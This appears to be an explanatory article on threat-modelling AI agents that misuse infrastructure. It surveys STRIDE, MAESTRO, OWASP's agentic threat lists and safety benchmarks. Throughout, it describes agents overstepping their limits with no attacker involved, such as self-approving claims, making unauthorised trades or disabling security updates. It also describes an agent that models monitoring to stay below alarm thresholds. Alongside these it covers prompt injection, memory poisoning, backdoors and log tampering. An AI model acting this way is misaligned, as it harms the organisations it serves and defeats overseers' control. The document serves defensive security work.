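# Threat modelling for autonomous AI agents that misuse existing infrastructure

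## What is a threat model, and when does an agent misuse infrastructure?

A threat model is a structured account of a system, what could go wrong in it, who or what could cause that, and the planned response. Software teams usually write one before a product ships, because flaws are easier to fix in a design than in finished code. *Threat modeling in practice*, a guide from the non-profit software-security foundation OWASP, lists the usual contents: a description of the system, the assumptions behind it, the potential threats, an action for each threat, and a way to check that the actions worked.

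Threat modelling was developed for programs that follow steps a programmer wrote. Teams now apply it to AI agents, which are AI models that work towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a text window for giving a computer commands), a browser or an email account. An agent can do damage without breaking into anything, by using logins and services that people gave it or left within its reach. Such use is infrastructure misuse if the owners of those services did not authorise it.

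### The four questions

Much current threat modelling follows four questions that Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. A team starts with "What are we working on?" and then asks "What can go wrong?" The third question is "What are we going to do about it?", and the last is "Did we do a good job?" Shostack (2024) defends this wording almost phrase by phrase in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, and some of his reasons matter more when the system contains an agent.

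Asking what we are "working on", rather than "building", keeps a team focused on the part of the system where a finding can still change the design. "What can go wrong?" avoids an argument about what counts as a threat and allows accidents as answers. In response to "What are we going to do about it?", a team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it (sometimes by dropping the feature), accept it, or transfer it to someone else. The last question, whether we did "a good job", covers both effectiveness and efficiency. Shostack's colleagues on the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles for the field, changed the wording to "a good enough job", which Shostack thinks helps beginners but loses some of the long-term view.

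*Threat Modelling*, from Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS), describes how teams there spread the questions over three sessions. Someone who knows the service talks the others through it while they stick notes on a diagram wherever something could fail. They then rate each threat's difficulty and its reward to the attacker from 0 to 5, and subtract the difficulty from the reward. A threat with a reward of 4 and a difficulty of 1 scores 3, so it outranks one with a reward of 5 and a difficulty of 4. After choosing responses, the team reviews progress about every two months and considers repeating the exercise each year or when it plans a large change to the architecture.

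### The vocabulary, by way of an expenses assistant

Suppose a company gives every employee an AI assistant that reads incoming email, picks out receipts and files expense claims in the finance system. A team modelling threats to it would list the assets, which Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines as things of value that need protection. These include money and bank details, but also all the other email in each mailbox, the assistant's own logins and the staff's trust in the service.

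The team would also draw a data-flow diagram, which shows the system's main parts and uses arrows for the data that moves between them. Here the arrows run from the outside world to the mailbox, then to the assistant, then to the finance system. The team would mark a trust boundary, often as a dashed red line, wherever data or commands pass between parts that the company trusts to different degrees. Because anyone can send an email but only employees can file a claim, at least one boundary belongs between the mailbox and the finance system. Microsoft advises that requests crossing a boundary often need a check on who is asking and what they may do, and that the data may need to be validated or blocked.

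The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For the assistant, this includes every attachment it opens. The glossary's definitions of *threat actor* include "an individual or a group posing a threat" and "the source of risk that can result in harmful impact". A fraudster fits both definitions, but an assistant that does harm without anyone directing it fits only the second, broader one.

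According to Microsoft, a well-written description of a threat names the actor, the preconditions, what the actor does and the consequences. In one possible entry for the assistant, a fraudster emails a receipt with instructions hidden in it. The assistant reads all incoming mail and can file claims without approval. It follows the instructions and files a claim that pays the fraudster, and the company loses the money. Prompt injection means trying to redirect an agent with instructions hidden in material it reads, and a successful injection hijacks the agent.

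The team should also write down its assumptions. Microsoft, for example, tells teams to challenge the assumption that all authenticated users have benign intent. The assistant is an authenticated user, but the word "intent" doesn't fit a language model well.

### What an agent adds

The company could have automated expenses without an agent. A script could look for attachments from a fixed list of airlines and hotels and copy the totals into a form, and a diagram could show every step in advance. An agent is less rigid. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes it as a language model together with tools, outside data sources, memory, planning routines and permission to act. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial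 Intelligence Agents* (2026), a public call for evidence, describes a model plus "scaffolding" software, also called the harness, which gives the model its instructions, tools and limits.

An agent's mistakes can do more harm when it has tools. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that a prompt injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the same tools. An assistant that can only read mail might leak it, and one that can also file claims might spend money.

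Mallah (2026) writes in *NIST RFI Response* that agents commonly hold broad credentials that never expire, need no approval for each action and stay valid even if the agent starts behaving oddly. Anyone who takes over such an agent can use every account it has access to. Mallah was writing for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with large-scale risks from AI. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an everyday example of overly broad access, an email assistant with write access to any inbox in the organisation.

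*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, points out that information stored in an agent's memory gives attackers a way to poison the agent over a long period. For example, a false note saved in March, saying that one supplier's invoices need no checking, could affect a claim in June.

Agents disrupt the old method most because nobody fixes their steps in advance. The model selects them at run time, based on what it reads and the results of its earlier actions. Zhang and colleagues warn that actions that look harmless individually can combine into a damaging chain. A diagram of the expected workflow is therefore not enough to answer the first of the four questions. The diagram also has to show what else the agent could reach, including routes that no designer anticipated.

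Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, found that respondents to NIST's request widely agreed that agents bring new threats, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. The respondents were self-selected, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners take a similar view and want organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks.

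### When use becomes misuse

When a chatbot drafts a fraudulent invoice, it produces harmful text that a person still has to send, but an agent with a mail account can send the invoice itself. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a shift from "thinking wrong" to "acting wrong".

The model in an agent produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions. A correctly completed claim form or password reset request contains nothing a content filter would flag, but submitting it can be misuse, depending on whose account the agent uses and for what purpose. A reader cannot judge either from the text alone.

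An agent can misuse infrastructure even when it has technical permission for every step it takes. The expenses assistant is allowed to open every message in the mailbox because it has to find the receipts. If it then uses a password-reset email to get into the payroll system, each step may pass every automatic check, but the owner of the payroll system hasn't agreed to any of it. An assistant that types 540 where the receipt has 450 has made an error in work the company asked it to do, which is not misuse. An action that one party authorises can still be misuse to another, such as when an employee clearly instructs the assistant to do something on a supplier's website that the supplier forbids.

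*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an old case of permission without authorisation at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Users of its compiler, a program that turns code into something a machine can run, could name a file for debugging notes. The company also collected statistics on the compiler's use, so it gave the compiler permission to write in its home directory, where the statistics file was kept. The billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the file for the debugging notes. The operating system let the compiler write to it because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

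Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user's and its licence's, with no way to indicate which one it was using for each request. Checking file names would not have fixed this, because some users might have a legitimate reason to send output to the billing file's directory. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user without a token for the billing file could not have directed the compiler's output there.

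The expenses assistant is in the same position as the compiler because it has an employee's authority and handles text from strangers. David C argues that its case is worse. A language model receives instructions and data as a single stream and predicts what comes next, which makes it "inherently confusable", so designers can reduce the risk but probably cannot remove it. One of David C's recommendations is to limit a model's privileges, while it handles a party's material, to those of that party. Receipts come from outsiders, who may not file claims, so under this rule the assistant could not file a claim while handling a receipt. The company would have to put a person or an ordinary program between the reading and the filing.

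The second idea is "living off the land". NSA's *Combatting Cyber Threat Actors Perpetrating Living Off the Land Intrusions* (2024) describes this as using tools already present on a system instead of bringing in malicious code. The accompanying guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) and its partners says the method works because administrators use the same tools for legitimate work, so the intruder's activity blends in, and because many organisations keep no record of normal use. When CISA's own testers used these techniques on the networks they assess, defenders rarely noticed.

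An agent starts with the working logins and unsuspicious tools that such an intruder has to acquire. Intruders favour local tools partly to hide, while an agent may use them because they are the tools it has. Mallah describes a "synthetic insider threat", an agent with legitimate access that models the organisation's monitoring and stays below the level that would set off an alarm. The argument concerns what capable agents could do in principle, so it is a good reason to test for the behaviour but weak evidence of how often it occurs.

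### Where the harm starts

NIST's call for evidence sorts the risks that a model brings to an agent into three groups. The first is attack through hostile data, which the agent may encounter while working (prompt injection) or the model may have been trained on (data poisoning). The second is a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone planted on purpose. The third is a model that nobody has compromised but that still threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. For a team that buys its model, it is more practical to group poisoned training data with backdoors, because in both cases the model was compromised before it arrived.

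In the fraudster's receipt example, an outsider redirects a sound agent. If the model itself were corrupted, the assistant might file claims correctly for months until some trigger appeared, and the company would find nothing in its own mailbox or finance system to explain the change in behaviour.

The usual methods of threat modelling are least suited to harm with no attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require reboots. This is specification gaming, in which an agent meets the literal terms of its goal but defeats its purpose. In the expenses office, an assistant told to clear all pending claims by Friday might find a manager's approval link in the mailbox and approve the claims itself. That would be an unsanctioned action, meaning one that no responsible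 person authorised, and it could happen without any outsider prompting it. Microsoft's advice to think like an attacker is of little help here, and the GDS score includes an attacker's reward, which doesn't exist in such cases. Shostack's question "What can go wrong?" still applies, as does OWASP's description of threat modelling, which includes protection against accidents.

NIST deliberately excluded from its request another origin of misuse, the human operator who uses an agent to carry out a cyberattack. A threat model still needs to include that person, because the services such an agent reaches belong to somebody. The operator may even be a member of staff. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-updating agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. Its permissions allow it to delete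 the logs, even though the request comes from someone outside the privileged IT group. The insider is a hostile operator and the agent is a confused deputy, so a team that classifies the case as only one of these will miss some of what needs fixing.

The finance system's log also may not show where a false claim came from. The claim can appear there as a valid action under the assistant's login, whether the cause was a hidden instruction, a backdoor, a badly framed goal or a dishonest employee. Mallah wants agents' logs to record the plans and tool calls behind each action, in a form that exposes tampering, and finds that consumer products largely lack such logs.

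## How do security teams build a threat model for an agent system?

A team may not be able to tell from logs why an agent acted, so it has to think through the possible causes before the agent goes live. The published procedures for agents follow the same order as older threat modelling. A team diagrams the system, marks the trust boundaries, lists the threats, ranks them, chooses responses and later reviews the result. Most of the new material concerns the list of threats, for which several groups have published categories and catalogues since early 2025. These schemes were mostly designed with attackers in mind. An agent that misuses an account without anyone prompting it fits some of them fairly well and others hardly at all.

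### Drawing the system

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats to agents and ways to counter them, includes a reference architecture that a team can adapt as its first diagram. The main parts are the incoming text and files, one or more language models, the tools and services that the agent calls, and an application that contains the agent's code. The architecture also includes supporting data stores, such as long-term memory and databases of documents that the agent can search. If there are several agents, the diagram also needs the messages between them and, in many designs, a coordinating agent that assigns the work.

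The team also has to add anything else the agent's logins can reach. OWASP warns that agents can inherit excessive permissions from a user's session or from a token that software uses to log in. They can also combine tools in ways that get round the limits on each one, for instance by fetching sensitive data from one service and putting it in a reply the user can read.

### Marking the trust boundaries

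Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026) works through the boundaries for an agent that books business travel. Bishop Fox is a security company that sells threat modelling, among other services. In the example, an employee asks the agent for the cheapest flights between two cities. The agent can consult staff profiles, company policy and a list of preferred vendors, use the company's approval process, and buy tickets through airlines' systems.

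Three kinds of actor deal with this agent. A legitimate employee may make a mistake, such as swapping the day and month in a date. A malicious person, inside or outside the company, may try to manipulate it. The third is another company's AI. Without breaking into anything, an airline could move part of its price from the ticket into fees, so that an expensive flight still looks cheapest to the agent.

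According to Bishop Fox, some organisations start by assuming that their own agents are insider threats. This puts a boundary between the agent and the company's internal systems, which designers might omit if they regarded the agent as ordinary company software. It also allows the threat model to include harm that an agent does without an attacker behind it.

Agentic Threat Modeling's *Case Studies*, part of an online playbook based on OWASP's guidance, recommends drawing a boundary around every server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Each boundary needs checks on identity, permissions and input, plus monitoring.

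The team also has to decide whose authority counts when a request crosses a boundary. To address the confused deputy problem, OWASP recommends giving the agent the least access it needs and checking that the user is allowed to do what the prompt requests. These measures stop users from exceeding their permissions, but they do much less when the request is proper and the agent finds an improper way to carry it out.

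### Listing threats with STRIDE

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed STRIDE at Microsoft in the 1990s to help teams think of threats. Its name comes from the initials of six categories:

- Spoofing: someone or something pretends to be another user or system.
- Tampering: someone or something changes data without permission.
- Repudiation: a party denies an action and no record can prove otherwise.
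- Information disclosure: data reaches someone who should not see it.
- Denial of service: legitimate users can no longer use the system.
- Elevation of privilege: someone gains permissions beyond those intended.

The team checks how any of the six STRIDE threats could occur at each part of the diagram. Bishop Fox first tries this on a simple version of the travel agent, which only looks up approved vendors and staff profiles in an internal database. Either the employee or the agent could alter records, or deny having opened them. If the agent has broader access than it needs, an employee might use it to do things outside their normal role. These threats would be almost the same with an ordinary program in place of the agent, so STRIDE is enough for this version.

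STRIDE becomes harder to apply once the agent can buy tickets. It suits systems whose parts behave predictably and keep to one role, but Bishop Fox argues that an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once. The travel agent runs a task, remembers information about vendors, sends employees' details to airlines and makes purchases. It may be a trusted insider to one process and a potentially malicious outsider to another.

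Huang (2025) makes a different criticism in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, that STRIDE doesn't cover the effects of several agents interacting or threats specific to AI, such as poisoned training data. Huang is a security consultant who co-chairs AI safety working groups at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Huang also reviews five other established methods, including PASTA, which simulates attacks in seven stages, and LINDDUN, which deals with privacy. Huang finds each useful but says they all need additions for agents. Huang argues for these conclusions without testing the methods on a working system.

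Huang and Bishop Fox both criticise STRIDE but would still use it. Huang calls it a usable starting point that needs a lot of extra material. Bishop Fox recommends it for a broad view of the environment around an agent, with a newer scheme for the detail. Bishop Fox also advises teams not to get bogged down in the models, because the best assessment is one that improves the system.

STRIDE has no separate category for infrastructure misuse. If the travel agent can write to the approvals database, someone might manipulate it into granting an approval, and Bishop Fox classes this as tampering. Elevation of privilege applies only when someone gains permissions beyond those intended, so it excludes the considerable damage an agent can do with the permissions it already has.

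STRIDE categorises threats by what happens and doesn't require an attacker. In several of Bishop Fox's examples, the agent itself tampers with the data or overloads the database. An agent with no attacker behind it could appear under any of the six headings, although a team could work through all six without thinking to look for such an agent.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang's own scheme is MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome), which the Cloud Security Alliance published in February 2025. It sorts threats into seven layers by the part of the system where they arise.

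| Layer | What it covers | A threat that Huang lists there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation Models | The AI model at the agent's core | A hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour |
| 2. Data Operations | Databases and other stores that supply the agent | Tampering with stored data |
| 3. Agent Frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | Malicious code in a software library |
| 4. Deployment and Infrastructure | The cloud or local machines that run the agent | An intruder moving from one machine to others |
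| 5. Evaluation and Observability | Testing and monitoring | False monitoring data that hides an incident |
| 6. Security and Compliance | Controls across all the other layers, including agents that do security work | An attacker taking over a security agent |
| 7. Agent Ecosystem | The applications and marketplaces where agents meet users | Manipulation of an agent into misusing its tools |

A team using MAESTRO first sorts the system's components into the framework's layers and records the agent's capabilities, goals and interactions. It then identifies threats within each layer and threats that cross layers. Finally, it rates each threat's likelihood and impact, plans and implements mitigations, and keeps monitoring.

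The search across layers is the most useful addition, because teams that each review one layer could miss an attack that spans several. In Huang's example, an attacker exploits a flaw in the container (layer 4), the packaged environment in which the agent runs, to reach the running agent. The attacker then puts malicious data in the agent's data store (layer 2), and that data poisons the next update of the model (layer 1).

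The layers are less useful for deciding where a problem belongs. Bishop Fox discusses the travel agent's excessive access to approval data twice, once under layer 6 and once as a layer 4 issue. This overlap matters little if one team fixes the permissions, but if different people own the two layers, each might leave the job to the other.

Infrastructure misuse is also spread across layers. Layer 4 covers the machines that the agent runs on, and most of the threats Huang lists there are attacks on those machines, such as hijacking them to mine cryptocurrency. The outside services that an agent can reach appear mainly in layer 7, under tool misuse, weak integrations and attacks on the agent's identity. Huang defines tool misuse as the result of someone manipulating the agent.

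MAESTRO partly covers agents that cause harm without an attacker. Huang faults older methods for neglecting unpredictable agents and misaligned goals, and the framework's cross-layer threats include privilege escalation by "an agent or attacker". But its examples tend to involve an attacker, such as a corrupted stock-trading agent that maximises losses, or a misaligned goal that spreads between agents after data poisoning.

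Bishop Fox gives a better example when it applies layer 7 to the travel agent. An agent told to find the cheapest flight might book for the wrong year because those tickets cost less. Bishop Fox proposes firm limits, such as a $250 maximum per flight and a rule that the agent may buy only from approved vendors. The agent would also have to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous.

### OWASP's threat lists

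OWASP's *Agentic AI* follows no particular method, because its contributors thought formal methods could deter newcomers and wanted to cover only threats that agents create or change. It refers readers who want a method to MAESTRO, but MAESTRO's creator, Huang, was a core contributor to *Agentic AI*, so this is not an independent endorsement.

The core of the document is a list of 15 threats, T1 to T15. Six questions about the system help a team find the ones that apply.

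| Question about the system | Threats to consider if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does the agent decide its own steps? | T6 intent breaking and goal manipulation; T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviours; T8 repudiation and untraceability |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 memory poisoning; T5 cascading hallucination attacks |
| Does it act through tools, commands or other systems? | T2 tool misuse; T3 privilege compromise; T4 resource overload; T11 unexpected code execution |
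| Does the system check the identity of users, tools or services? | T9 identity spoofing and impersonation |
| Does it need people in order to work? | T10 overwhelming the human in the loop; T15 human manipulation |
| Does it involve several agents? | T12 agent communication poisoning; T13 rogue agents; T14 human attacks on multi-agent systems |

A revision in December 2025 added insecure protocols between agents (T16) and compromise of the supply chain (T17).

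Infrastructure misuse is much easier to find in OWASP's threat list than in STRIDE or MAESTRO. Under T2, an attacker tricks an agent into abusing its tools while it stays within its authorised permissions. In one scenario, a customer-service agent extracts valuable customer records and sends them out through an automated email system. T3 includes an attacker who exploits an agent's access to several company systems to move from human resources to finance. T9 includes the theft of an agent's long-lived login, which lets an intruder use company services directly and bypass the safeguards in the agent's chat interface.

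OWASP defines T2, T3 and T9 in terms of an attacker. T7 is the main category for agents that cause harm without one. OWASP's summary table defines it as harmful behaviour that arises "without direct malicious input", for example because the agent misinterprets a goal. A longer description a few pages later is less clear, because it refers to attackers exploiting prompt injection or the AI's tendency to bypass constraints. The scenarios below it still include a trading agent that makes unauthorised trades to meet profit targets, with no outsider involved.

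The document then applies T7 to three example systems. In two of them, an attacker causes the behaviour. In the third, an agent that manages home security cameras approves suspicious access requests to avoid user complaints, without anyone manipulating it. A team that relied on these examples could easily mistake T7 for one more kind of attack.

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (April 2025) uses MAESTRO's layers to apply the threat list to systems of several coordinated agents. Agentic Threat Modeling lists the further threats identified this way as T16 to T47. These numbers now clash, since T16 means insecure protocols between agents in the December revision but inconsistent decisions by a model in the playbook's version of the guide. Threat models that cite threats by number should therefore also name the source document.

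OWASP published a shorter list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, in December 2025. Its entries, coded ASI01 to ASI10, are hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and privileges, compromised supply chains, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust, and rogue agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who led the project, link most of the entries to real incidents.

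The shorter list gives more space to harm without an attacker. According to the summary in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, agents may misuse tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned input, and may unintentionally reuse or leak inherited credentials. Both are fairly clear cases of infrastructure misuse. The last entry, rogue agents, covers what Sotiropoulos and colleagues call "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", but in the longer list a rogue agent (T13) is one that is malicious or compromised.

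The categories are still sometimes applied inconsistently. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use an incident at the coding company Replit as their example of a rogue agent. OWASP's longer document, revised the same month, lists the incident under supply-chain attacks, although it attributes it to poor separation of test and live systems, tools without isolation, and unvalidated prompts. A team that searched its records for only one of these categories could miss the incident.

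### What MITRE ATLAS adds

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, which *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes as a catalogue of adversaries' tactics and techniques against systems that use AI. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue for conventional networks. A tactic is an attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system, and a technique is a way to achieve it.

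A team can use ATLAS to expand a brief entry such as "tool misuse" into the steps an attacker would need to take, then check its defences against each step. OWASP refers readers to ATLAS for the wider range of threats to AI that its own list leaves out. Infrastructure misuse can appear in ATLAS as part of an attack, but because ATLAS catalogues adversaries' methods, it has no obvious place for an agent that misuses infrastructure without an adversary behind it.

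### Ranking the threats

A team with a list of 15 or 47 threats has to decide which to deal with first. Huang recommends rating the likelihood and impact of each threat for the team's own system and placing it on a matrix. Agentic Threat Modeling's *Quickstart* offers a much faster version that takes 30 minutes, with ten minutes for the top threats and five each for the business context, the layers, the trust boundaries and the first mitigations. This may be enough to start with, but five minutes is very little time to work out everything an agent's logins can reach.

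Likelihood is hard to judge when there is no attacker, and OWASP describes T7 as a threat at an early stage. Impact is easier to estimate, because a team can see from an agent's permissions that it could delete payroll records, even if nobody can say how often agents do such things. Bishop Fox likewise emphasises overall impact and how much risk the organisation will accept.

### Choosing responses: OWASP's expense agent

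OWASP provides six "playbooks", each with steps to prevent, respond to and detect a group of threats. The playbooks most relevant to infrastructure misuse cover tools and identity. A team should grant access to a tool only when the agent needs it and revoke it straight afterwards. Tools should run in an isolated environment that the system resets or destroys after each use. Credentials should expire quickly, and monitoring should look for sequences of commands that bypass a policy.

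One of OWASP's three example systems is an agent that processes employees' expense claims. OWASP describes it in one sentence as extracting information from claims, processing the attached documents and routing them through the company's financial workflow. A diagram of the system would also have to include the components mentioned in the threats OWASP goes on to describe, which are a memory, an email tool, changeable access roles, a logging agent, human reviewers and a separate agent for human resources.

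OWASP applies nine of its threats to this system. The mitigations come from its general table and playbooks, which match mitigations to threat numbers and are not specific to expenses.

Two of the threats concern the agent's judgement. In the example of memory poisoning (T1), an attacker keeps submitting slightly altered fraudulent transactions. The agent flags them at first but later approves them as normal. OWASP's mitigations include checking material before the agent stores it and keeping snapshots of its memory that staff can restore. In the example of goal manipulation (T6), instructions hidden in a submitted document lead the agent to put speed above security and approve large payments without verification. OWASP suggests having another model check whether the agent has departed significantly from its goals.

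Infrastructure misuse is clearest under T2. An attacker submits a malformed but syntactically valid invoice, which leads the agent to export customer records and email them to the attacker. Email is a trusted function, so nothing checks the message further. Suggested mitigations include validating before a tool runs, limiting how often the agent may use it, and logging every call.

In threat T3, an attacker exploits a weak check to make the agent switch from a restricted role to an administrator's. OWASP recommends narrow permissions and close monitoring of role changes. In the rogue agent example (T13), a compromised human-resources agent uses its payroll permissions to grant fraudulent salary increases. Under the playbook for multi-agent systems, the company should isolate such an agent and revoke its privileges.

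Other threats hide the fraud or overwhelm the people who might notice it. An attacker gets the logging agent to remove fraudulent transactions from the logs (T8), or manipulates messages between agents to produce false reconciliation reports that conceal withdrawals (T12). OWASP recommends signed, immutable logs and authenticated messages between agents. An attacker can also use prompt injection to send reviewers thousands of low-priority approval requests, until they approve high-impact fraudulent transactions without scrutiny (T10). For this threat, OWASP recommends automating low-risk approvals and reserving human review for the serious ones.

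The mitigations can conflict. The playbook for tools requires explicit user approval whenever an agent runs a tool for a financial function. In an expenses system, this could cover most of what the agent does and create the problem in T10, too many approval requests. A team would have to choose a threshold, such as an amount of money, above which a person must approve, because OWASP doesn't set one.

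The remaining threat, T7, should include cases with no attacker. OWASP first describes an agent that changes its own logic to achieve a goal, at the expense of the company's security. In the example that follows, however, an attacker exploits the agent's targets for processing speed to get fraudulent transactions through. The example omits the possibility that an agent with the same targets might skip checks without any attacker.

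As Agentic Threat Modeling summarises it, the multi-agent guide's version of the expense case gives more attention to failures that need no attacker, though it also lists attacks. The agent might approve a receipt once and flag the same receipt the next time, because a language model's output can vary. It might apply an old expenses policy because nobody has updated its document database, or go straight from gathering data to approval because of a flaw in the workflow.

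In the sequence the playbook rates most dangerous, the model invents an expenses rule, the document search returns a passage that seems to support it, and the agent approves a claim on that basis. The error passes through three of MAESTRO's layers. For systems that handle money, Agentic Threat Modeling therefore recommends hard limits, mandatory human approval and "circuit breakers" that halt an agent automatically.

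It also requires preventive controls to work outside the model, because nobody can rely on a language model to comply. OWASP's mitigations for T7 include external measures, such as policy restrictions and human confirmation, but also training models to refuse harmful tasks. For infrastructure misuse, the external controls deserve priority. For example, a payment system that rejects any transfer above a limit will do so whatever caused the agent to request it.

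### Reviewing the model, and automating the work

With agents, teams often have to repeat the last step, checking whether the work was good enough. Huang advises monitoring continuously and updating the threat model whenever the system changes. A new tool or login can create routes that were not on the old diagram, and repeating the whole exercise by hand takes time and expertise.

Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRIDE*, tried to automate much of threat modelling. Their system adds a category to STRIDE, "A", for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, poisoned context, subverted reasoning and unsafe use of tools. A user supplies a diagram of the system being assessed, and three AI models that can interpret images each list threats, the components affected and possible mitigations. A language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, then reconciles the three lists into one threat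 model.

Bandara and colleagues trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 synthetic records generated by software. They used two-thirds for training and split the rest equally between validation and testing. They plotted one model's error during training, and its error on the validation examples stayed above its error on the training examples, at times three times as high. They acknowledge this as a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and may do worse on new ones.

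The researchers also compared the models' answers before and after training. One model at first found only a prompt injection risk in its diagram. After training, it also found poisoned context and unsafe tool use, and suggested mitigations. A second model improved similarly. To evaluate the final step, the researchers compared gpt-oss's combined answer with the individual ones.

Bandara and colleagues call the system accurate, but they don't report how many threats it correctly found, missed or invented. They also don't compare it with human threat modellers. Their examples show that training made the models produce fuller answers in the expected format. This doesn't establish accuracy, because a longer list of threats may include more false ones.

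ASTRIDE would probably identify some infrastructure misuse as unsafe use of tools. It would have difficulty identifying a route missing from the diagram, because it works from that diagram. The category it adds consists of attacks, so an agent acting without an attacker again doesn't clearly fit.

### Does any scheme work better than the others?

The closest thing to a comparison comes from Nguyen and colleagues at Crew Scaler, who scored 16 security frameworks on how well they cover threats to multi-agent systems. They had an AI model generate about 1,700 candidate threats from a long technical description of such systems, and a professional with an Nvidia certificate in agentic AI reviewed them. The final list had 193 main threats in nine categories, and the researchers scored each framework against each threat on a three-point scale.

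OWASP's agentic security work had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%, and the highest coverage for the design phase. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had the highest coverage for development and operation. Five threats received no coverage from any framework.

The headline figure of 65.3% should be read cautiously, because Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covers a majority of any single category. One possible explanation is that the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3. A framework that covered nothing would then still get 33%, and 65.3% would mean an average score of about 1.96, just under the 2 that the researchers treat as the minimum to expect.

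The frameworks were weakest on non-determinism, the tendency of agents to behave differently on the same input, with an average score of 1.231. Data leakage was next, at 1.340. The low score for non-determinism is consistent with the framework documents, which cover attackers more than agents that go wrong unaided. But an AI model drafted the list of threats, and a different list could change the order.

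Nguyen and colleagues measured what the frameworks contain, but a team may find more real problems with a short list it uses well than with a long one it copies into a spreadsheet. No one appears to have published an experiment comparing what different teams find when they use STRIDE, MAESTRO or OWASP's lists on the same agent system, or tracking the systems afterwards to see which had fewer incidents.

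## Why have AI threat models concentrated on what the model says?

OWASP's threat lists cover what agents do with their tools, but critics say that most work on AI safety has been about what models say. Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier research dealt only with threats in a model's individual outputs. This criticism fits red-teaming up to about 2023 and many safety tests since. It is less true of recent research on agents, although relatively few tests in that research examine harm that starts with the agent itself.

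### What the counts show

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm under agreed rules. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers that red-teamed text-based language models or agents, found by searching research databases in June 2025. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader judged successful. The usual graders work on text. Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "harmful") were used in 39 papers, another language model as judge in 35, and a simple search for refusal phrases in 14, often in combination.

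Benchmarks, standard sets of tests for comparing models, show a similar pattern. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 of them and found that 170 test only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as bias or a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training). It describes weaknesses in models' use of tools as "largely unexplored". *Mind the GAP* (2026), a paper on the difference between safe text and safe use of tools, cites this review as finding that the overwhelming majority of benchmarks evaluate text. That is an interpretation, because Yu and colleagues classified benchmarks by how well people understand the risk, not by whether they test a model's text or its actions.

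Both reviews may overstate the focus on text. Yu and colleagues collected papers from machine-learning, language-processing and fairness conferences and a preprint library, but not from security conferences. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have missed industry reports and preprints.

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) looked specifically for tests of behaviour and found 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. Only two appeared in 2023, and growth was fastest in 2025. In 28 of the 40, software scores the agent by fixed rules, for example by checking the state of the test environment afterwards.

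One of these benchmarks, AgentDojo, gives an agent simulated email, banking and travel services and plants hostile instructions in the data the agent reads. It then checks what the agent changed. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) calls such benchmarks the right basis for measuring what agents do, but objects that they report only whether an attack succeeded. A permanent deletion and a leak of data to outsiders can therefore get the same score.

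Researchers also test actions, and the results suggest that checking text alone misses many violations. AgentLeak, a privacy benchmark for multi-agent systems by Li and colleagues, covers the messages between agents, their shared memory and the data they send to tools, as well as the systems' outputs. Audits that looked only at the outputs missed 41.7% of the violations.

### How red-teaming came to focus on chatbots

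Red-teaming originally concerned an adversary's actions rather than words. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. In the 1980s, America's National Security Agency began using red teams to assess classified computer systems. To find out what an intruder could do, a modern cybersecurity red team may try to enter a building, trick employees with fraudulent emails or move from one computer to another.

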